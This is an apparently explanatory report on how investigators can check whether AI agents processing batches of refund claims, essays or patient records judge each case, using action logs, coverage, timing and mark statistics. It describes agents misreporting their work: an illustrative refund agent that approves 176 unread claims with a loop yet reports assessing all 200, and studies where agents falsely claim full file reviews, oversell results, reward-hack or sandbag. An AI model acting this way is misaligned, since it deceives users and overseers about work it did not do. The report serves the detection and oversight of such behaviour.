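Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one per prompt and using a *cached prefix* to limit the cost. The instructions go first, in identical form each time, so that the provider can store its processing of them and charge less for reusing it. If the instructions have *S* tokens (the word fragments that models process), a case has *L*, and the provider charges a fraction *c* of the normal price for cached text, each case costs the equivalent of

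cS + L tokens alone, compared with S/k + L in a batch of *k* without caching.

If the instructions take 3,000 tokens, each claim takes 500, and cached text is billed at a tenth of the usual price, a claim costs the equivalent of 800 full-price tokens alone and 620 in a batch of 25. Without caching, a claim run alone would cost 3,500. These figures leave out the model's output and the cost of first storing the instructions, and some providers don't cache short prefixes. Even so, the shop could afford to run a sample of claims alone whenever it gives the agent a large batch.

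## Checking the record of what the agent read and did

The tests so far infer how an agent worked from its decisions. A log of its actions can show this more directly. In the refund example, the log shows that the agent opened 24 of the 200 claim files and recorded a decision on each, 21 approvals and 3 denials. It then ran this loop on the other 176:

```
for claim in remaining_claims:
    decisions[claim] = "approve"
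```

The agent nevertheless reported that it had assessed every claim against the policy. Nobody could have discovered the loop by reading that report more closely. Shin makes this argument with the *data processing inequality*, a theorem implying that no analysis of a text can extract more information about an event than the text contains. If an agent writes "I assessed every claim" whether or not it did, the sentence carries no information about which happened.

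### What a log can and can't show

**Coverage**, the share of cases whose content the agent opened, is 24/200, or 12%. The agent can't have based the other 176 decisions on the content of the claims unless it got the same facts some other way, such as from a summary spreadsheet. It may well have properly judged the 24 claims it did open, because if a fifth of all claims are bad, a careful agent would deny three or fewer of those 24 about a quarter of the time.

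High coverage proves much less than low coverage, because an agent can open a file without judging its contents. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off a single mathematical proof that contained a planted error. In some runs, the model approved the proof, restated the faulty step in corrected form and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The researchers suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file, though they haven't established this.

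An agent can also open a file but read only part of it. In 17.8% of the runs in which agents opened every file, they read fewer than half the lines. The investigator should therefore check whether the decisive lines, such as the return date and the proof of purchase, appeared in the agent's tool output.

**The order of reading and deciding** can show that an agent didn't judge a claim individually. For each claim, the investigator notes when its content first reached the agent and when the agent last wrote its decision. If the agent last wrote the decision before receiving the content, the decision can't depend on that content. The investigator uses the last write because an agent might fill the whole column with "approve" as a placeholder and correct it later. Reading before deciding is weak evidence of judgment, since an agent could load all 200 claims and then approve them all.

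**Effort per case** is how much the agent writes, or how long it takes, between opening a claim and deciding it. If the agent wrote about 150 words of reasoning on each of the first 24 claims and nothing on the rest, it may have stopped judging each claim individually. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a technical report on a model for workplace agents, describes a similar signal. Its audits compare runs and look for unusually high reward earned with little work.

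Low effort can also have innocent explanations. Some claims are simple, a model may judge a short claim without writing anything down, and some providers don't reveal a model's full reasoning. Timings also depend on how busy the provider's servers are. The solo runs from the previous section provide a baseline. If the model writes 150 words on a claim given alone but none on the same claim in the batch, the difference is worth investigating.

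**A script that writes decisions** needs reading before anyone draws a conclusion from it:

| What the script does | What it may mean | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "approve" for every claim on a list | A constant rule | Whether the agent had already judged those claims |
| Searches each claim for the word "receipt" | A surface rule | Whether the policy makes a receipt decisive |
| Copies decisions from a list the agent typed | Saving finished work | Whether the agent read each claim before adding it to the list |
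| Sends each claim to a language model | Individual judgment | Whether each request contained the full claim and the policy, and whether the script used the answer |

A loop like the one in the refund log could be harmless. An agent might read all 200 claims, note the 40 it wants to deny, and use a loop to fill in "approve" for the other 160. The coverage figure rules out that explanation here because it shows that the agent didn't read all the claims.

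**Reasons that cite nothing from the case** are another warning sign. The investigator can list the dates, sums and items in each reason, then look for them in the claim and in what the agent had read by that point. A reason with no such details may be only a stock phrase. A detail that appears in nothing the agent had read is more serious, because the agent must have guessed or invented it. Correct details don't prove that the agent used them to decide the case.

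### How often agents misreport what they read

Smyth and colleagues built a test called OverclaimBench to measure how often agents leave files unread and what they then tell the user. It has five review tasks:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a review of cloud infrastructure settings (100 files)
- a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)
- a check of mathematical proofs (240 files)
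- a work plan drawn from a software team's backlog (519 files)

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the first three tasks, leaving 1,140 runs in total. The eight commercial models ran in their makers' command-line tools, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code.

In 67.9% of runs, the agent never opened at least one file. This count is lenient, because reading a single line counted as opening a file. A judge model was then given the agent's report and a list of which files it had and hadn't opened, and classified what the report disclosed. In 52.8% of the 774 incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything, and in 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. In total, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading.

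| Model | Runs with unread files | Of those, claimed a full review | Of those, didn't mention the gap | Misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 95% |
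| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 82% |

The judge's classifications were stable. It classified each incomplete run eight times and gave the same answer every time for 91.1% of the runs. When its answers differed, most of the differences were over whether a report claimed full coverage or just didn't mention the gap, and both count as misleading.

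In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. Other reports were misleading without containing a false statement. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but compiling a file doesn't show the agent its text, and the agent had never opened 85 of the modules. The refund agent could also truthfully say that it had "processed" 200 claims. An investigator should check which logged action a verb like "processed", "evaluated" or "cross-checked" refers to.

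In one run on the same tasks, Claude Opus 5 honestly reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and named a group of 113 unread proofs as the main gap in its review.

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. These figures pool tasks of different difficulty, so unread files may not explain the whole difference. Agents that admitted a gap at least let their users know that the review was incomplete, but they missed even more defects (76.8%), partly because admissions were more common in the proof task, where the defects were harder to find.

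Smyth and colleagues also tested whether helper agents, or *subagents*, would solve the problem. Each of six models did each of the five tasks 20 times with subagents required and 20 times with them forbidden, for 1,200 runs in total. Requiring subagents raised the average share of files opened from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

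Despite that rise, using subagents reduced the total number of misleading reports from 276 to 183 out of 600, because the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. But when a review was incomplete, the user was less likely to be told.

Shin's results may seem to conflict with this because the two experiments measured different things. OverclaimBench counted a file as opened whichever agent opened it. Shin measured whether agents followed the prescribed procedure, and found that removing the tools for delegating work raised compliance from 0% to 75%.

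OverclaimBench has only five tasks, and its developers refined them mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. Models might also have behaved better because they suspected a test, in which case the true rates of skipped reading and false reporting would be higher. The agents wrote one overall report instead of a decision on each file, so the results don't show how often agents fill in a default for cases they skip.

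### Verdicts without the evidence

Unread files matter most when they contain facts needed for the decision. In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested agents on cases where the first page often suggests the wrong decision and the decisive evidence is elsewhere. In the online-shop tasks, for example, a refund request might look fraudulent until the agent checks the order history. The researchers listed the pages each case required and measured the share the agent visited.

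With ordinary instructions, the eight models visited between 27% and 51% of the required pages in the shop tasks, and between 43% and 62% in tasks about moderating Reddit posts. In tasks about suspicious Wikipedia edits, most models visited close to 30%. Much of that came from the starting page, which loaded automatically, so the agents had rarely looked any further. These averages don't show how many verdicts lacked essential evidence, but agents clearly often decided with much of it missing.

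The decisions could still be right. Qwen-3 235B scored 76.7% for its decisions on the Reddit tasks but 30.3% for its reasoning, which a judge model compared with the true facts. Decisions scored higher than reasoning in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and task type. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because a decision earned 80% credit if it was an acceptable alternative to the best one. Even so, the pattern is what one would expect if the decisions didn't depend on the facts that should settle them.

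Sakib and colleagues also extracted numbers, names and web addresses from the agents' reasoning and compared them with the known facts and the pages each agent had visited. They found invented facts in 12.6% of 2,424 runs. An investigator can check the refund agent's reasons the same way.

The problem is only partly that the agents couldn't find the pages. On average, more specific prompts raised the share of required pages visited in the shop tasks by 16 percentage points and the decision score by 11.4 points. But some of those prompts contained keywords from the answer key, so the results don't show how well the agents could have investigated unaided. The models are also older than today's best, and each run covered one case rather than a batch.

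### Comparing reports with logs

Coverage tests only the claim that the agent read everything. A fuller check breaks the agent's report into separate claims and compares each with the log. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* for 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. One researcher labelled the claims in each report and another verified the labels. They counted a claim as unfaithful if it contradicted the record or went beyond what the record established. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%).

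The researchers also examined 339 such claims from another set of SWE-chat reports, in which a user had challenged the agent and the agent had conceded. Most of these claims (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. In the largest subtype (32.4%), the agent said the work was complete when a required part was missing. Only 3.8% misstated which actions the agent had taken. This sample can't show how common silent blanket rules are, because it includes only problems that users noticed.

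Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector on the model GPT-6 Astra. It receives a report and the log of the work that preceded it, picks out the claims that can be checked against the log, and gives a verdict on each with supporting evidence. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports they had labelled.

Of the claims that it flagged, 90.93% were unfaithful according to the human labels. This is its *precision*. It flagged 86.98% of all the unfaithful claims, which is its *recall*. The *F1 score* combines the two:

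F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.9093 × 0.8698 / (0.9093 + 0.8698) = 0.889.

The same calculation for faithful claims gives 0.972. The average of the two, the *macro-F1*, is 93.06%. Like balanced accuracy, macro-F1 penalises a detector that always gives the more common answer. A detector that called every claim faithful would have an F1 of zero on the unfaithful ones, so its macro-F1 couldn't exceed 50%.

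The instructions seem to matter a good deal. When the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found only 59.71% of them and raised more false alarms. However, FaithDetector can be too strict. It flagged an agent's claim that an installation command had created a file because the agent hadn't checked for the file, even though the command normally creates it. Yang and colleagues also warn that their labels may share errors with the detector, which would make the detector look better than it is.

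### Why another estimate is only 2%

In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. Its headline rate for agents that misrepresented their success was about 2%, which seems to contradict these results. The study covers 8,600 sessions, more than half of them from SWE-chat, the same collection that Yang and colleagues used.

The headline rate covers only severe cases. Transluce judged 4,788 SWE-chat sessions for overselling, where the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is. It found some overselling in 34.7% of them and classed 1.8% as severe. A severe case had to be flagrant, such as an invented test result, or have serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into live use. The 34.7% figure is close to Yang and colleagues' 37.24%, but Transluce counted sessions while Yang and colleagues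 counted reports, and their criteria differed.

The setting makes a difference as well. In Transluce's own coding sessions, the rate was 5.7% for any overselling and 0.1% for severe cases.

Neither rate estimates how often agents skip cases. Transluce decided not to measure laziness because it is hard to prove from a transcript that an agent neglected to do something. In open-ended programming, nobody has a full list of what the agent should have done. Omissions are easier to prove in a batch, because the investigator has a list of the cases and can check each one against the log.

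### Using a model to read the logs

An ordinary program can calculate coverage, check whether the agent read before it decided, and find commands that write decisions. Smyth and colleagues measured coverage this way and used a model only to interpret the agents' reports. A model is useful for working out what a script does, or whether a reason fits its claim, when there are more logs than people can read.

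CAISI, which is part of the US standards institute NIST, has published advice based on its own searches for cheating in agent logs. For the refund batch, it translates into these steps:

1. Give the reviewing model the original instruction, the refund policy and the coverage figures. CAISI's reviewers struggled to infer from a transcript whether an agent had succeeded, and became more reliable when they also received the intended solution.
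2. Include examples of what does and doesn't count. A loop that approves unread claims counts, but a loop that saves finished decisions doesn't.
3. Start with a rule that flags too much, such as any script that writes to the decisions file, and narrow it after people have checked the results.
4. Use several models independently. Where they disagree, the rule may be unclear.
5. Ask for the message number behind each flag, so that a person can find the passage quickly, and keep that person's verdicts for testing later versions.

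People at CAISI confirmed each case of successful cheating it reported, but CAISI cautions that its tool may have missed others. To reduce false alarms, Transluce had a second model review every case its judge called severe. The second model had to make the best argument that the behaviour was absent before deciding whether to overturn the verdict.

Even an accurate reviewer can produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested reviewers on a labelled collection of agent runs. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the best caught about 80% to 90% of the bad runs. Suppose the shop checks 1,000 batches, of which 20 contain a blanket rule. A reviewer that catches 85% would find 17 of them but also flag 49 of the 980 good batches, so about three-quarters of its alarms would be false.

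OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report from November 2026, covers a study that appears to be *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, October 2026). In the study, AI auditors caught about 98% of reward hacking in agent logs, but only 40% of their alarms were right. They also caught 71% to 81% of cases of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, but all of those cases were synthetic. None of these rates is specific to blanket rules, which may be easier or harder to spot than other kinds of reward hacking.

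Large investigations can also be expensive. Hall and Thompson describe how METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR used AI to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long, and spent roughly $400,000. The shop's logs would be far smaller, and a person can check a flag by looking at the coverage figure and reading one script.

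Some failures are visible only when an auditor analyses several logs together, as Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*. If the refund agent gave each claim to a separate subagent, each log might contain one plausible approval, and an auditor would have to compare all 200 to see that approval was the default.

The reviewing model may also take shortcuts when it receives hundreds of logs. The investigator should record which logs the model opens and mix in some where the agent is known to have used a blanket rule, as with the planted cases in the original batch.

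## Evidence from grading

Dozens of studies have compared language models' marks with human ones. Most of those described here gave the model one essay per call, so they can't show how often agents apply a blanket rule to a batch of essays. However, they show what marks look like when a model judges every essay imperfectly, a pattern that an investigator could mistake for a blanket rule.

### Marks bunched in the middle

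*Close in Order, Off in Scale* gave 18 open-weight models 1,000 essays by American school pupils, one at a time, with the official six-point rubric. Every model's scores were less spread out than the human scores. Overall, 97% of the models' scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. Essays that people scored 6 got a mean of 4.00 from the models, and essays that people scored 1 got 2.15.

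On simple measures of agreement, the models barely differ from an agent that gives every essay a 3. Human graders gave 372 of the essays a 3 and 849 a 2, 3 or 4, so that agent would match the human mark 37% of the time and come within a point of it 85% of the time. The models matched the human mark 36% to 49% of the time and came within a point of it 82% to 95% of the time.

But a constant rule would give the best and worst essays the same mean. It also can't produce a correlation with human marks. If A stands for the agent's marks and R for the reviewers', the correlation is

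r = cov(A, R) / (σ_A × σ_R),

where the covariance, cov(A, R), measures how far the two sets of marks rise and fall together, and each σ is a standard deviation. If A never varies, the covariance and σ_A are both zero, and r is undefined. If some marks stray from the constant at random, r will be near zero, and with 1,000 essays it would be more than 0.06 away only about one time in twenty. The models' median correlation was 0.53.

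An agent that judges some essays and gives a default to the rest is harder to rule out. Suppose an invented agent marks 400 of the essays, picked at random, exactly as people did and gives the other 600 a 3:

| | The 18 models | Invented agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean mark for essays that people scored 1 | 2.15 | 2.20 |
| Mean mark for essays that people scored 6 | 4.00 | 4.20 |
| Standard deviation, relative to human marks | 0.62 | 0.63 |
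| Correlation with human marks | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Share of marks that are 2, 3 or 4 | 97% | 94% |
| Human 1s that also get a 1 | 8% | 40% |
| Human 5s and 6s that get a matching mark | 3% | 40% |

The first five rows hardly distinguish the invented agent from the models, but the last two do, because the invented agent uses the whole scale whenever it judges an essay, while the models rarely gave an extreme mark even to the best and worst essays. The models were therefore compressing their marks generally, not judging 40% of the essays well and skipping the others. An investigator can make the same check on clearly excellent or poor essays. If some get the right extreme mark and the rest get a 3, the agent may be using a default. If most of the poor ones get a 2 and most of the excellent ones get a 4, compression is more likely.

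Part of the gap between the models' means and the human marks may come from errors in the human marks. The essays with the highest marks include some that people marked too generously, so even a perfect grader would give that group lower marks on average. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested for this using four sets of English essays that two people had each marked. The study grouped the essays by the first person's marks but compared the models' marks with those of the second person, whose errors should be independent of the grouping. Compression remained in two sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the other. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, the narrow spread of the models' marks doesn't depend on grouping essays by human marks, but the gap in means may exaggerate the compression.

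Compression also depends on the instructions. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B score each essay independently. On the collection that *Close in Order, Off in Scale* sampled, human marks had a standard deviation of 1.01. The model's marks had a standard deviation of 0.72 when the prompt gave only the scale, and 0.91 when it included the full rubric. An investigator should therefore check that the agent had a detailed rubric before treating a narrow spread as a sign of neglect.

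A model trained on human marks can still give more middling scores than human raters do. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested a version of Gemma 3 trained on 480 marked essays. The model scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, one at a time, and Gayed sorted the scores into low, medium and high bands. The medium band held 60.1% of the model's scores and 54.3% of the human raters' scores. The model gave medium scores to 42.3% of the essays that human raters had rated low and 27.0% of those they had rated high. It gave high scores to two of the low-rated essays.

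The model was within one band of the human rating for 99.98% of the essays, which proves little because an agent that rated every essay medium would be within one band 100% of the time. The success rates for each band are better evidence of judgment. The model was right about 57.6% of low essays, 84.9% of medium ones and 73.0% of high ones, for a balanced accuracy of 71.8%. Rating everything medium would give 33.3%. The mutual information between the model's bands and the human ones is about 0.47 bits, compared with zero for a constant rule. Gayed's results therefore show real judgment, with ratings mildly compressed toward medium.

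### Essay length as a surface rule

A grader that rewarded length alone would produce varied marks that correlated with human ones. The earlier check that controlled for length showed that the models in *Close in Order, Off in Scale* weren't grading on length alone.

The researchers also built a grader that did nothing but count words. It learned from 100 human-scored essays how many words each mark required. They measured its agreement with people by *quadratic weighted kappa*, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It can be written as

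κ_w = 2 cov(A, R) / [σ_A² + σ_R² + (μ_A − μ_R)²],

where each μ is a mean mark. Like ordinary kappa, it gives a constant rule a score of zero.

The word counter, a crude surface rule, agreed with people better than any of the 18 models did. It scored 0.688, and the best model scored 0.604.

The comparison gave the word counter an advantage, because it had been fitted to human marks. Even with the same fitting, the average of the three best models reached only 0.621. But combining that average with length gave 0.758, close to the 0.745 reported for agreement between human raters. The models' marks must have contained information about quality that length did not.

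Some newer commercial models did better without any fitting. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.748 on the first 50 essays, though the small sample makes the 95% interval wide, from 0.588 to 0.853.

Controlling for length tests for only one surface rule, and the results vary between sets of essays. Kucia and colleagues also found that Llama's marks correlated less strongly with length than human marks did on the American pupils' essays (0.47 compared with 0.71), but more strongly on essays by English learners (0.33 compared with 0.18). An investigator should run the check on the batch being investigated instead of relying on a published result.

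Gayed found another possible surface effect. Among essays that human raters placed in the medium band, those by speakers of European languages scored 0.33 points higher on the model's five-point scale than those by speakers of East Asian languages. The bands are broad, so the European-language speakers may have written better essays within the band, or the model may have reacted to features of the writing that shouldn't count. The study can't separate these explanations. The difference is too small to have determined most of the scores.

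### Harsh marks that still follow quality

A low κ_w can be misleading because the formula lowers the score when the agent's marks don't follow quality, but also when the agent is consistently harsh or uses too little of the scale.

When Llama marked the grammar of the English learners' essays with a full rubric, for example, its κ_w was only 0.163. Its marks were 0.95 points too low on average, and their standard deviation was 0.37, compared with 0.69 for human marks. That looks close to a constant low mark. But rearranging the formula gives

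cov(A, R) = 0.163 × (0.37² + 0.69² + 0.95²) / 2 ≈ 0.12,

and so r ≈ 0.12 / (0.37 × 0.69) ≈ 0.48. This is approximate, because the published figures are averages over two groups of essays, but the marks clearly rose and fell with the human ones. The model was judging grammar on a harsher and narrower scale.

Severity also varies widely between models. In a preregistered comparison, Sunkavalli had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, with one essay per call. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest averaged 189 points below. All 12 had similar correlations with the human marks, from 0.47 to 0.56, so a harsh grader can't be identified from correlation alone. A low average mark also isn't proof that a grader has stopped judging each essay.

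A harsh grader can look like one that fails everybody by default. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, judged against human marks. Sunkavalli estimated the model's average error from 100 human-marked essays and corrected for it. Wrongful fails fell to 10% of the essays, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%. The same correction wouldn't help an agent that gave every essay the same mark, because they would all still be on the same side of the pass mark.

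Changing the model can also shift scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same Brazilian essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 did. If an agent suddenly starts failing most of a class, an investigator should check whether the model has changed before suspecting a blanket rule.

### One impression spread over several marks

When a rubric asks for several sub-scores, a model may base them all on one general impression of the essay, which is known as the *halo effect*. A student with good ideas and poor grammar might get a similar mark for both. This failure is similar to applying a blanket rule, because each sub-score ignores some of the facts that should determine it, but it occurs within each essay, and marks still differ across the batch.

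Sunkavalli measured halo by removing the part of each sub-score predicted by the essay's overall quality, the model's severity and the criterion's difficulty. Essays with a high remainder on one criterion tended to have high remainders on the others. When six of the cheaper models scored each criterion in a separate call, the median correlation between remainders fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six models. This test wasn't preregistered.

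It is unclear whether models show more halo than people. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that they might, but it used different exams for the models and the people. A later comparison on the same exams found that no model showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. To test for halo in a batch, an investigator could add grammatical errors to an essay without changing its argument and see whether the mark for argument also falls.

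Asking for many verdicts in one call can also push a model towards one answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had two models judge whether answers to medical and scientific questions met a list of criteria, either one criterion per call or all in one call. Given the whole list, the small Qwen2.5-3B answered "true" more often at every position. It accepted more of the criteria that the answers met, but also more of those that they didn't. The larger GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

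Of these results, this one is the closest to a drift towards a default, but it differs from the pattern in which an agent judges the first cases and neglects the rest. The small model shifted towards "true" more in the early and middle parts of the list than near the end. Each call also covered a single answer, so the experiment batched criteria, not cases. Zhang and colleagues found that the small model's written critiques supported its verdicts less often when it judged the whole list at once, which is another reason to compare an agent's reasons with its decisions.

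*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* made a similar comparison with six larger models. On research reports, which averaged about 7,000 tokens, judging several criteria per call changed balanced accuracy only slightly, sometimes for the better. On records of coding agents' work, which averaged about 49,000 tokens, every model lost balanced accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more. The loss could come from a drift towards "yes" or from mistakes in both directions, and balanced accuracy doesn't distinguish the two. The researchers attribute the loss to the models having to make several decisions from evidence scattered through a long record.

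### Errors within the range of human graders

Results from Estonia are more favourable to the models. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) tested them on essays from the country's 2024 trial exams, 781 from the 9th grade and 764 from the 12th. Two people had marked each essay on nine criteria. The models judged one criterion of one essay per call, so that the score on one criterion couldn't affect the others.

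Depending on the model, 46% to 68% of its total marks fell within the human range for the 9th-grade essays, and 36% to 55% did for the 12th-grade essays. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old.

Karjus and colleagues used a generous range for the human totals. For each criterion, they took the lower and the higher of the two human marks, then added up the lower marks and the higher marks separately. If each grader was stricter on different criteria, this range is wider than the gap between the graders' totals. A model's total could also fall within it without the model having judged the essay. The 9th-graders' average was about 16 out of 27, so an agent that gave every essay a 16 would be within range for many of the middling ones. The separate errors for each criterion are somewhat better evidence, since on some criteria, such as vocabulary, the models came about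 as close to the average human mark as individual graders did.

The 12th-grade results include another shifted scale. GPT-4.1 scored those essays 4.68 points higher than people did on average. A prompt with stronger instructions against leniency reduced the difference only to 4.27 points.

Human marks are uncertain. In Estonia's 12th-grade exam in 2024, 8.5% of 7,672 essays needed a third assessment because the first two marks differed by more than 30%. Of the 96 students who appealed, 60% got a higher mark. An investigator who has only one human mark per essay can't tell how much of an agent's disagreement with that mark is normal.

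### An agent grading a folder of exams

The study closest to the behaviour at issue is AlGhamdi's *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026). AlGhamdi, who taught a computer graphics course at a Saudi university, gave Claude Code a folder of 60 handwritten exam papers and a detailed marking scheme. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, graded one paper as a sample. It then received a single instruction to grade the other 59 and chose to divide them among ten subagents, each with five or six papers. Grading the whole folder took about 45 minutes.

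AlGhamdi had already marked every third paper, 20 in all, without seeing the agent's marks. The two sets of marks had a correlation of 0.97 and differed by an average of 0.85 points out of 20.

A correlation that high leaves little room for a default. If an agent judges a random share *f* of papers perfectly and gives the average mark to the rest, both the covariance with the human marks and the variance of its own marks are *f* times the human variance, so

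r = fσ² / (√f σ × σ) = √f.

A correlation of 0.97 corresponds to an *f* of 0.94, or about one default mark among the 20 papers. If an agent judged only half of them, the expected correlation would be about 0.71. The sample was spread across the folder, so neglect confined to the last papers would probably have shown up.

The agent's comments are further evidence that it read the papers. AlGhamdi judged 92.8% of the agent's explanations for lost marks accurate, which would be hard to achieve with stock phrases. The agent's marks were also very consistent when it regraded 15 other papers a week later, but a surface rule would have produced consistent marks too.

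AlGhamdi found something like a surface rule on individual answers. One recurring error was "keyword matching without conceptual depth", in which the agent responded to the right terms without checking whether the student understood them. The agent was also less reliable on questions that required a drawing. These errors affected particular questions, and the high correlation rules out a keyword rule that decided most of the marks regardless of quality.

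The results may not carry over to larger batches, because no subagent had more than six papers. AlGhamdi was also the only human grader. The study measured agreement, consistency and the accuracy of feedback, but not how much of each paper the agent read.

*Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) describes a course in which an agent grades folders of homework and the instructor reviews its drafts before students see them. Other setups put several answers into one prompt. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) does this and includes an instruction to grade each answer "independently". Such an instruction doesn't guarantee independent marks, and Xie and Alanwar found that regrouping short answers changed many marks but barely affected accuracy. No published study appears to have tested whether a single agent, given a whole class's essays and no subagents, stops judging them individually.

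## Evidence from medical triage and document screening

The triage studies described here gave the model one patient at a time, or two people to compare, so they can't show an agent neglecting part of a batch. But in one, a model gave nearly every patient the same rating, and others produced patterns that an investigator could mistake for a blanket rule. The screening studies did use batches, including one of more than a thousand records.

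### Too few patients at the most urgent level

Most US emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1, for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment, to level 5, for those who will need no tests or procedures. A nurse assigns level 2 to patients who are at high risk, confused or in severe pain. For the remaining patients, the nurse chooses level 3, 4 or 5 mainly by how many kinds of test or treatment they will probably need.

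*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five models on 9,368 patient descriptions built from a Boston hospital's records. Each description gave the patient's age, sex, main complaint, vital signs and medications, plus an invented first name. All five models underused level 1. Nurses assigned it to 16.8% of patients, but Gemini 3 Flash assigned it to only 1.6% and rated 78% of the true level-1 cases as level 2.

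Gemini's other results suggest that it was not following a default, even though it almost never used one of the five levels. Its weighted kappa (κ_w) against the nurses' ratings was 0.598, whereas a constant rule would score zero. Its ratings also correlated with patient outcomes. Of the patients it rated level 1, 84% were later admitted to hospital, transferred or died, compared with about 54% at level 2, 28% at level 3 and 5% at levels 4 and 5. Ratings that ignored the patients' condition would have produced similar shares at every level. These results rule out a constant rule and random ratings, but not a rule based on a surface feature that correlates with serious illness.

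Missing information may explain much of why level 1 was seldom chosen. The descriptions left out the patient's appearance, breathing and mental state, and any warning from the ambulance crew, all of which can lead a nurse to choose level 1. A model that isn't told a patient is struggling for breath may reasonably choose level 2.

Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, saw the same reluctance in GPT-4o on records from the same hospital. They note that each reference rating there came from one nurse's first assessment, which is prone to mistakes. With a plain prompt, κ_w was 0.562 on the hospital records but 0.923 on case studies from the index's handbook, which describe patients more fully and have settled answers. The difference suggests that thin descriptions and unreliable reference ratings cause much of the disagreement, although models may also have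 seen the handbook in training.

### A near-constant rating after a change of prompt

Young and Matthews also tried a prompt that told the models to reason step by step before choosing a level. With this prompt, Gemini 3 Flash put 93% of patients at level 1. Its κ_w fell from 0.598 to 0.006, and it matched the nurses' rating 17.8% of the time, close to the 16.8% it would have matched by rating everyone level 1.

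Lack of ability doesn't explain this, because the same model had rated the same patients far better with the shorter prompt. Young and Matthews suggest that when the models listed a patient's risk factors one by one, they treated each as a reason to rate the case more urgent. A program may also have misread the final level, which happens more easily when a long answer mentions several levels. An investigator who got this result should read a sample of the answers before drawing any conclusion. The episode shows how a near-constant rule looks in the measurements, but it is not a silent replacement of judgment, because the model never claimed to have assessed a whole batch.

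One measurement missed it completely. When Young and Matthews swapped the patient's sex and first name, Gemini changed 11.7% of its ratings with the ordinary prompt and 11.6% with the step-by-step prompt. If the 7% of ratings that weren't level 1 had fallen on patients at random, the two versions of a patient would have disagreed

2 × 0.07 × 0.93 = 13.0%

of the time. The observed rate is close to that, so most of the exceptions probably had little to do with the patient's condition. A flip rate of nearly 12% can therefore come from a model that mostly follows the patient's condition or from one that mostly ignores it.

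### Reacting to a patient's sex

Young and Matthews also tested two of the models by changing only the patient's sex and keeping the name. Gemini 3 Flash changed 19.2% of its ratings and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed 11.0%. When Gemini received identical descriptions twice, it changed only 2 of 499 ratings (0.4%).

These flips show that neither model gave everyone the same level, but not that either model weighed the medical facts, because a surface rule or random variation can also make ratings flip. Random variation may account for many of them. In another condition, the researchers removed the name, age and sex from every description. They present this as a way to reduce bias, but it also works as a repeat run, since the two versions of each patient's description should then be identical.

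| Model | κ_w with the ordinary prompt | Flips after swapping name and sex | Flips with name, age and sex removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.598 | 11.7% | 0.5% |
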